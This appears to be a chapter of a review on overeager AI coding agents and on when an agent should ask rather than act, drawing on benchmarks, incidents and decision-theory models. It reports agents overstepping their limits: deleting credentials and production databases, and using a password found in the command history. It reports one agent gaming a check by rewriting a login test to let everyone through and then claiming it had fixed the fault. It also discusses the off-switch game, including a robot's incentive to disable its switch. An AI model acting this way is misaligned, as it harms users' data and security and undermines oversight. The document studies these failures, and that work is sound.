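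In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents in casual terms to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, .env.old, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live database and another service. Three of the agents deleted the credentials, and one of the three, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

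The user had said what to do and in which folder, but not which files counted as rubbish. A cautious agent would have deleted the two obvious files and asked about the others. Claude Code would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changed something or read a file marked as sensitive. Their OverEager-Bench contains 500 harmless requests, each with a trap. They ran four agent products with up to six models, for about 7,500 runs in total, again with approval prompts turned off.

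Traps also arise in tasks other than tidying. In one scenario, a test of an administrator's page fails with an "unauthorized" error, and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code rewrote the login check to let everyone through, then reported that it had fixed the fault. In another, the user wants to deploy a service to a staging system, which is a test copy of the live one. The agent searched the command history for a database password and used it. Both agents did what the user literally asked, but in ways she would probably have refused to allow.

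#### Writing the limits down

In a smaller set of 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. When Claude Code ran GLM-4.6, a model from another company, removing that statement raised the rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

This matters to anyone designing such a test, because an agent that has just read a list of limits doesn't have to work them out. It also suggests that users can prevent some damage by writing the limits down.

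It is unclear how much overstepping explicit statements of scope can prevent. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of cases without a statement of scope and 11.8% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. One model's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one version of the set and 6.6% in another. Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect as an upper bound.

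#### Two studies that disagree about the harness

In OverEager-Bench, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as asking before it continues and the other three as permissive. Asking first did not appear to reduce task completion, since agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than agents in the other three.

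These results don't establish that asking first solves the problem. The experiment had also disabled confirmation in OpenHands, so the low rates don't come from a user refusing bad calls. A later study by the same researchers reversed the ranking.

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses and counted 19.51% of 10,000 runs as overeager. Rates for individual combinations of model and harness ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. OpenHands had the highest average rate of the four harnesses, at 36.16%, and Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 42.8% of its OpenHands runs.

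SNARE searches for scenarios that make an agent overstep. It sorts them into 120 groups, according to the kind of overstep they invite and the way the user's consent appears. Each group starts with two counters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at 1. An overeager run adds 1 to $\alpha$ and any other run adds 1 to $\beta$, so the estimated rate for a group is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

After four runs, a group with three oversteps has an estimate of 4/6, or 67%, and a group with none has 1/6, or 17%. The program draws a random value for each group from a distribution around its estimate and favours the groups with the highest draws. Groups with higher estimates therefore tend to get more runs, but the others are still run occasionally. Each kind of overstep also has a minimum number of runs. These minimums take up 360 of the 500 runs for each combination, and the search allocates the other 140.

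Because of this search, the 19.51% figure is probably higher than a random choice of scenarios would give. Qu and colleagues call it an elicitation rate, which measures how often their method can bring out the behaviour, not how often it happens in ordinary use. But the search may not be the main reason the figure is high, since agents did not fall into the traps more often as the program learned.

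Two other choices look more important. The program added pressure to the prompts, such as a claim that a demonstration would start in five minutes or the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". A user who had written that sentence would have little reason to object to one extra deletion. SNARE also counted any run that added or removed a file in the workspace, even if the user would have been happy with the change, so an agent that left a scratch file behind could score the same as one that deleted somebody's data.

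The broader count may explain much of the reversal for OpenHands, so neither study shows which harness is safest. Both found that the choice of harness changes an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation between combinations and the model for 21%.

### Research agents

Guessing is a different problem when the agent only searches and writes. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long report with citations. To see what people leave out, the team first compared the questions that three junior researchers asked such an agent over two weeks with the versions they settled on after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final question included information missing from the first. The researchers had added the question's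 scope (such as a period or place), the correct technical term, or the kind of answer they wanted.

Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from existing tests. In a question about bleeding in the brain, for example, they replaced the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". Three research agents answered both versions, and an automated judge scored every answer against the requirements of the complete question.

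The agents' answers met the user's needs less well when the question was incomplete. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking. They also searched more widely than they did for complete questions, and based their search terms less on the user's question and more on what the model had learned in training.

Their citations, however, supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would see no sign that the agent had answered a slightly different question. Only the user, who knows what she meant to ask, is likely to notice. The same is true when the classifier returns the wrong help page, but she can reject that in a minute, whereas a report may take her an hour.

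### Incidents

In 2026 a coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that provided a system used by car-rental businesses. According to Ji and colleagues' summary of the reports, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, but its instructions did not confine it to staging. It guessed which system to act on and chose the live one. Qu, Zhang and colleagues add that no one was prompted to confirm the deletion, and that the backups stored alongside the database were deleted too. Without credentials that could reach the live data, the agent could not have damaged it by guessing wrong.

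In a similar loss in July 2025, Replit's software-building agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The lost data included 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies, according to the AI Incident Database, as cited in *SNARE*.

This case is a weaker example of an incomplete instruction, because a freeze already limits what the agent may do. The instruction may have left unclear whether the freeze covered the data as well as the code, but a careful person would have assumed that it did. In a similar failure in one OverEager-Bench run, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" even though the prompt explicitly said what was out of scope.

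Anthropic has described cases from its internal incident log in which agents guessed at details that users left out. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the agent was guessing at the scope of the clean-up. Another user said "cancel my job", which made the action clear but not which job to cancel. The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose one with a similar name and deleted it.

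These cases are less extreme than the loss of a whole database, and users can probably learn more from them about everyday risk. A colleague would have understood either request or clarified it with a single question.

### What the tests can't settle

These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because nearly every task contains a deliberate gap or trap. In UnderSpecBench, only a quarter of the prompts name the object exactly, and only one version in 32 is explicit in every respect. A different mix of prompts would have produced a different overall percentage. Comparisons within a test are more reliable because they depend less on the mix.

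The scoring can also be too strict. UnderSpecBench recognises one safe action for each job, although an expert might defend another. When people reviewed 50 runs from OverEager-Bench, they agreed with the scoring program on 19 of the 25 it had marked as overeager. The other six came from one type of scenario. The reviewers found no overeager runs that the program had missed.

Most of the models are no longer the newest, and several were small. Newer ones may do better, but progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues compared generations within four model families and found that later Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

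A more basic objection is that users often want the agent to guess. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't want a question about every file. In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-V4 asked least often and acted in 83.0% of runs, yet it had the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8%. A user who could undo every mistake with one click might reasonably prefer it to a model that asked in four runs out of ten. The people in the research study worked out what they wanted only after reading a first answer.

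The objection is a good one where mistakes do little harm, so a low rate of questions isn't a fault in itself. It is much weaker on a shared production system, where DeepSeek-V4 acted almost exactly as often as on development systems (83.0% of runs against 83.1%).

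## When should an agent ask instead of acting?

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much the question would inconvenience the user. A short calculation combines these quantities.

### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, $V$ the value of the right action, $L$ the loss from a wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting on the guess is worth $pV - (1-p)L$ on average. If the agent asks and the user answers correctly, it does the right thing every time, which is worth $V - c$. Asking is therefore better when

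$$(1-p)(V+L) > c$$

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the user's resulting loss, which includes both the damage, $L$, and the missed benefit, $V$.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "delete the old deployment". A deployment is an installed, running copy of a program, and this server has two that could count as old. The agent's best guess is 70% likely to be right. Deleting the right one saves the user 10 minutes. Answering a question takes her 4 minutes, because she has to stop her work, look at both deployments and reply.

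If she can restore a wrongly deleted deployment in one minute, acting is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 1 = 6.7$ minutes and asking is worth 6, so the agent should go ahead. If she would need 100 minutes to rebuild it, acting is worth −23 minutes and asking is still worth 6. Asking is better whenever recovery would take her more than about 3.3 minutes.

The calculation so far assumes that the user always answers correctly. If she is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth $(1-e)V - eL - c$. If one answer in ten is wrong and the deployment can't be restored, asking is worth $9 - 10 - 4 = -5$, which is better than guessing but worse than leaving both deployments alone.

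| What the agent does | Wrong deletion costs 1 minute | Wrong deletion costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 6.7 | −23 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 6 | 6 |
| Asks, and the answer is wrong one time in ten | 4.9 | −5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Lowering $L$ can help more than asking. A working backup raises the value of guessing without asking from −23 to 6.7 minutes, slightly more than the value of asking a user who always answers correctly. If the user sometimes answers wrongly, the backup is far better than the question, and it would be worth spending up to 6.7 minutes to make the backup.

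### Acting, asking or leaving things alone

Choosing between these options by their expected value predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the idea to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and could offer to put an appointment in her calendar. It was unclear whether she wanted any help, whereas the user of the agent on the server clearly wants something deleted.

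Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: the assistant acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal or doesn't. With $A$ for acting, $G$ for the goal and $E$ for the evidence in the message, the expected utility of acting is

$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

The expected utility of acting is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, and so is the expected utility of not acting. The assistant should act if the probability is above the point where the lines cross. Asking adds a third line. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than doing what the user wants, so asking is best in the middle of the range. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

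If the agent is unsure whether the user wants a particular deployment deleted, asking leads to the deletion and yields $V - c$ if she does, and yields $-c$ if she doesn't. Where $p$ is the probability that she wants it deleted, asking beats doing nothing when $p > c/V$, and acting beats asking when $p > 1 - c/L$. When $L$ is 100 minutes, the agent should do nothing if $p$ is below 40%, ask if it is between 40% and 96%, and act if it is above 96%. When $L$ is one minute, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should act if $p$ is above about 9%.

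LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted help. Users could control how often it interrupted them by changing the utilities or setting the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also argued that the thresholds should depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. When LookOut guessed wrong, it opened a calendar window that the user could close. An agent with shell access can do far more damage, so it should be almost certain before it acts.

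### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement in the expected outcome from learning something before choosing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language-model agent should ask. If $W(b)$ is the value of the best available action given the agent's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ are its beliefs after hearing answer $y$, the value of a question $q$ is

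$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,W(b_y) - W(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and stops when no question is worth its cost.

This refines the basic rule, which compares asking only with acting. If a wrong deletion would lose the user 100 minutes, the agent's best option without an answer is to do nothing. A perfect answer raises the outcome from 0 to 10, so it is worth 10 minutes, and it would be worth no more if the wrong deletion did greater harm. Under the basic inequality, the agent would ask a question that takes 12 minutes, because $0.3 \times 110 = 33$ is more than 12, but the user would be better off if the agent left the server alone.

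An answer that can't change what the agent does has no value. Learning who created a deployment could tell the agent a lot about its history without affecting whether to delete it. A common alternative is to choose questions by information gain, which is how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that this can reward questions with no bearing on the task. (Some methods for training agents to ask also use information gain, and the next section covers them.)

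Suri and colleagues calculate the value of a question from the possible arguments of a tool call. Suppose a user wants to cancel a subscription but has three, and each can be paused or ended permanently. Without further evidence, each of the six possible calls has a 1/6 probability of being right. Asking which subscription she means raises that probability to 1/2 for the agent's best guess, while asking whether to pause or end it raises it only to 1/3. The agent should therefore ask about the subscription first. Neither the value of a question nor Suri and colleagues' scoring depends on how much harm a wrong call would do.

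Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent could respond to stakes. In one game it had to identify one of 100 animals, and in another, choose among 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, while the penalty for each question was the same in both games. The comparison methods asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model reported enough confidence, and the researchers tuned them separately for each penalty.

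With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value-of-information method beat the best tuned alternative when the penalty per question was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 points. At 0.05 it scored 5.01 against 3.65. At 0.10 it lost by 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than never asking. In theory the method should stop asking before the penalties outweigh the benefits of its questions, so it must have overestimated their value. It still did better than most fixed rules, without any tuning.

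Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared their method with an agent that always asked. In a simulated kitchen, agents cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than the agent that always asked. The method had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about as many preferences as the agent that always asked but needed only about one eleventh as many questions, so most of that agent's questions were evidently unnecessary.

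### The off-switch game

A person who can stop an agent can also provide information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that has one action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know the value $U$ of the action to her. Its incentive to wait is

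$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead.

A fully rational person allows an action exactly when it is good for her. Suppose deleting a deployment is worth 10 to her with probability 0.7 and −100 otherwise. If the agent waits for her decision, the expected value is 7, because she permits the good deletion and blocks the bad one. Switching off is worth 0 and acting without asking is worth −23. If the bad deletion is worth −1 instead, waiting is still worth 7 and acting is worth 6.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

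Waiting in this game is equivalent to asking Horvitz's question, except that the game doesn't count the user's time. If waiting takes 4 minutes of the user's time, its value falls from 7 to 3, and acting is better when the deletion is easy to reverse. Confirmation also differs from clarification, because when the person blocks an action, the robot stops without learning what she wanted instead. Waiting is therefore worth 7, while a clarifying question that identified the right deployment would be worth 10, minus the time the user spends on it.

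#### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person decides wrongly one time in ten. If a bad deletion has a value of −100, waiting has an expected value of 3.3 and is still the best option. If the value is −1, waiting has an expected value of about 6.3 and acting 6.7, so the robot should not consult her even when there is no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't let the child switch it off.

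They also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is more likely to allow actions that are better for her. The other term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random, like a power cut. A robot that is certain of the value has $\sigma = 0$, so it can only lose by waiting for someone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot estimates a person's preferences from signals she sends. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves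 its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

This model of human error may overstate the value of approval prompts. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading is as likely to miss a disaster as a trivial mistake. (A later section reports how often people make such errors.) If her decisions are unrelated to the value of the action, waiting for her answer can never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping.

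Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for agents with many tools.

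The game covers one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. Current language-model agents don't calculate these payoffs before each tool call, so the results are more useful as advice to designers about when deferring to a person makes sense.

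### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The methods above need a probability that the designer can trust. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The paper's system, KnowNo, controls robots that follow everyday instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the robot should ask which one the person means.

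KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option whose probability passes a cut-off. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if several do.

The cut-off comes from calibration examples in which the right option is known. For 400 examples and a target success rate of 85%, the procedure is:

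1. For each example, subtract the probability that the model gave the right option from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
2. Sort the 400 scores from low to high and take the 341st, because $401 \times 0.85$ rounds up to 341. Suppose it is 0.9.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of falling within the first 341 places, in which case the right option is in the set. This property is called coverage:

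$$\Pr(\text{right option is in the set}) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the user accepts, here 15%. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky choice of calibration examples. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences.)

With this cut-off, an agent that assigns probabilities of 62%, 25% and 8% to three deployments would ask about the first two. If the first had a probability of 93%, no other could reach 10%, so the agent would delete the first without asking.

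The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets then get larger and the robot asks more often. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. It still met the 85% target, but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L. In a test where a real robot sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, close to its target of 75%, compared with 38% when the robot couldn't ask for help. But with KnowNo the robot asked for help in 92% of the trials, so most of the improvement depended on someone being available.

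#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the calibration examples. A company that calibrates an agent on a development system loses the guarantee if it gives the agent access to production, or if it adds a tool that changes which instructions users give. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always chooses the right option when it appears in the set, and supplies the right action when the answer is E.

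The model's input must describe the scene completely, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that the description is complete. In their tests, a robot asked for "the cup" may have to search several rooms before it discovers that there are five cups. Similarly, a coding agent that has listed the deployments on one server but not on another may know of only one candidate and so have no reason to ask.

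Coverage is also an average over all tasks, so it can hide frequent failures on the tasks where failure matters most. If one job in ten is a deletion, an agent could succeed in 92% of routine jobs and only 22% of deletions and still reach 85% overall.

Finally, the rule for asking doesn't account for the loss from a mistake. It would make an agent ask about two deployments even if the user could restore either with one click. For an irreversible deletion, 85% success is too low. With $V = 10$ and $L = 100$, the user would be better off if the agent did nothing once the error rate exceeds about 9%, even ignoring the burden of questions. A designer can set a stricter target for dangerous tools, but would still have to estimate $L$ to choose it.

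### When the estimates are wrong

An overconfident agent can follow the basic rule and still do great damage. Suppose it estimates a 97% chance that it has found the right deployment, when the true chance is 70%, and acting on the wrong one would lose 100 minutes. It calculates that acting is worth 6.7 minutes and asking is worth 6, so it acts, even though acting is really worth −23 minutes.

Models estimate these chances better on some tasks than on others. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals, but less so for medical diagnosis, where more was at stake. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be overconfident and that most commercial services don't reveal the model's word-by-word probabilities. KnowNo needs these probabilities to compute its scores. A developer who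 can't see them usually has to ask the model to state its confidence.

Matsnev prompts the model separately for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, arguing that a single confidence value is not enough to decide when to ask. An agent shopping for a shirt might have low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the user didn't give a size, but only the missing size calls for a question. In simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, the separate estimates improved the average F1 score by 73% over a single confidence value. F1 combines the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked with the share of its questions that were needed. The agent still asks whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes.

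More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini ambiguous questions at several levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers think the model used the extra effort to compose a better answer, without checking whether it had understood the question.

#### Misjudging the loss

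An agent may believe there is a backup when none exists, or when deleting the data would also delete the backup, as happened at PocketOS. If there is a 10% chance that the deployment's backup is useless, the expected loss from acting rises from 1 minute to 10.9, and asking becomes better than acting. Even a one-in-40 chance is enough to make asking better. Checking that a backup works may therefore be more useful than refining the guess about what the user meant.

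The tests in the previous section suggest that agents hardly take the loss into account, since they acted about as often on production systems as on development ones. A developer who wants $L$ to affect the decision may have to build it into the harness, for example by requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything that has no backup.

#### The cost of many questions

A rule that judges each question alone can approve too many questions. Suppose a task has 20 uncertain details, and asking about each one saves the user 5 minutes on average but takes her 4 minutes to answer. She spends 80 minutes answering and gains 20 minutes overall. If each answer actually takes 6 minutes, she loses 20 minutes instead, so a small error in $c$ can turn a gain into a loss when it is repeated across many questions.

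The published methods penalize questions in simple ways. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although they acknowledge that the effort of answering is hard to model. Suri and colleagues penalize only repeated questions about the same detail. Their agent stops asking when the net value of the best question falls below a set fraction of the probability of its best guess. The penalty prevents repetition, but it doesn't account for the annoyance of ten separate questions about ten details. An agent can reduce that annoyance by putting related questions in one message.

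An agent that looks only one question ahead can make the opposite mistake and ask too little. If the user has to specify both a region and a version before the agent can identify the deployment, neither question may seem worth asking on its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

#### Users who don't know the answer

The person who asked for the deletion may not know which deployment is old. If she admits this one time in ten and the agent then leaves the server alone, asking is worth $9 - 4 = 5$ minutes. If she instead picks the wrong deployment and the deletion is irreversible, asking is worth −5 minutes. A question that offers only two deployments as answers encourages her to guess, and adding "I'm not sure" as a third option takes almost no effort.

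### Alternatives to asking

An agent that isn't sure what the user means can state its assumption and proceed. It might reply, "I took 'old' to mean the March deployment and deleted that one." If the guess is wrong, the user corrects it and the agent tries again. Let $k$ be the total loss from a wrong guess, including the correction and any harm done in the meantime. Acting is worth $V - (1-p)k$, which is better than asking when $(1-p)k < c$. With $p = 0.7$ and $c = 4$, the loss from a wrong guess can be up to about 13 minutes, more than three times the loss from asking, because it occurs only 30% of the time.

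Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents take advantage of this. When simulated users could correct an answer, only the value-of-information method needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. The result has not been tested with real people, who may not notice that an answer is wrong. It also concerns answers to questions, which do no harm before the user corrects them. If an agent states its assumption only after an irreversible deletion, the user can no longer prevent the loss.

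Where a wrong action would do lasting damage, the agent can often take a reversible step first. It could stop the old deployment from running but keep its files. Suppose this gives the user 8 of the 10 minutes' benefit, and stopping the wrong one costs 5 minutes. The guess is then worth $0.7 \times 8 - 0.3 \times 5 = 4.1$, compared with −23 for deleting at once. Horvitz recommended the same approach as "doing less": if LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the right week and let the user choose. (A later section explains how undo and staged changes work in agents.)

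The agent can also look the answer up. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a rule for questions of fact, where a model can answer from memory or search first. If $p_{\text{da}}$ is its chance of answering directly and being right, $p_{\text{ret}}$ its chance after a search, and $\gamma$ a discount for the delay and expense, it should search when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}} \geq p_{\text{da}}$$

If an agent has a 70% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 95% chance after searching, and a discount of 0.9 applies to the search, then searching is worthwhile, because 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is greater than 0.7.

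On the server, the agent could check which deployment has had no visitors for a month. If this raises its chance of being right from 70% to 95% and takes the equivalent of half a minute, acting afterwards is worth about 9 minutes when the deletion is reversible, which is better than guessing or asking. When the deletion is irreversible, acting after the search is worth only 4 minutes, and the agent should still ask. But it can now ask a better question by telling the user which deployment is idle.

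But records don't contain everything. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent plans from incomplete records while an operator knows facts that appear nowhere else. A program that solves the planning problem calculates how much each missing fact matters, so people don't have to judge whether a question was worthwhile. Because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, the agent has to work out what to ask about.

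A search can also make a wrong guess look well founded. Ruth's assistant could learn from her sent mail which drawings the client had, but not which ones she was willing to lose.

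## How can agents be taught to notice gaps and ask useful questions?

An agent must notice that information is missing before it can apply a rule for when to ask. It must then ask a question the user can answer and change its plan in response. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these skills separately in *Ambig-SWE* and found that a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Their test uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from Python projects. An agent has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check the result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short version of each issue that left out details such as error messages and code snippets. They then ran agents in three settings:

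- **Full:** the agent gets the complete issue and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets the short version and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the short version and can question a simulated user. This user is GPT-4o, which has the complete issue and a list of the files that need changing. If neither contains the answer, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

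The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, and three models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder. All six solved significantly more issues when they could ask questions, with a relative gain of up to 74%. At that rate, an agent that solved 20 issues in 100 without asking would solve about 35. Even with questions, Sonnet 4 reached only 89% of its success rate on complete issues, and Llama only 54%.

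The prompt in this experiment required the models to ask questions. Without that requirement, they ignored the user on most issues. The 74% therefore shows how much answers can help an agent, but it is weak evidence of how well agents do when they must decide for themselves whether to ask.

### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, each agent received either the complete issue or the short, incomplete version and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, a moderate prompt told it to check that it had all the necessary information before going ahead, and a strong prompt told it that asking was critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of incomplete issues on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

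| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

For most models, the prompt changed how often they asked much more than how well they chose when to ask. Llama went from asking about half the time to almost every time, and Deepseek asked less often as the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Only Sonnet 4 under the strong prompt did well on both counts. The short versions looked very different from the complete issues, so telling them apart should have been easy.

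Half of the issues in the experiment were incomplete. If only 10 in every 100 were, Sonnet 3.5 under the moderate prompt would ask about 9 of those 10, but also about 22 of the 90 complete ones. Roughly seven in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary, and a user who gets that many pointless questions may well turn them off.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to answer questions about financial tables. The model never asked for clarification when told to answer directly. When told to ask first, it asked every time, and its answers were worse than if it had not asked. When allowed to choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

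Models have long tended not to ask questions. In 2024, *Learning to Ask* tested models on NoisyToolBench, a collection of flawed requests, and found that they made up missing arguments. Newer models can do better in simple cases. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding models, the user wants to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order, while the older CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking. But a model that is good at a task won't necessarily ask questions about it. Qwen 3 Coder solves fully described issues about as well as Sonnet 4, yet it never asked a question unless the prompt forced it to.

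#### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev's method of separating these two kinds of doubt uses only prompting. Before each action, the model rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing) and explains its rating. At 0.5 or above, it must ask for clarification. Rating the request first makes the model consider any gaps before it commits to an action.

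How well this works depends heavily on the model. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 had an F1 score of 0.76 for asking at the right times, while GPT-5.1 scored only 0.15 because it asked about barely one in ten of the incomplete requests. The best threshold also varies, so a developer would have to tune it for each model and each kind of work. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's score on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88 but lowered its score on shopping tasks from 0.61 to 0.19.

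The extra instructions may also distract the model from its task. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the average success rate was 28.6% when the model reported a single confidence value and 27.0% with the full method. The drop is small, but Matsnev looked at tasks the agent failed only with the full method and found that it had often spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

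#### A separate detector

Another approach is to have a second model look for gaps. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster pair the coding agent with a detector that looks for missing information. On an incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Matsnev's result suggests that this may be because the coding agent no longer has to divide its effort.

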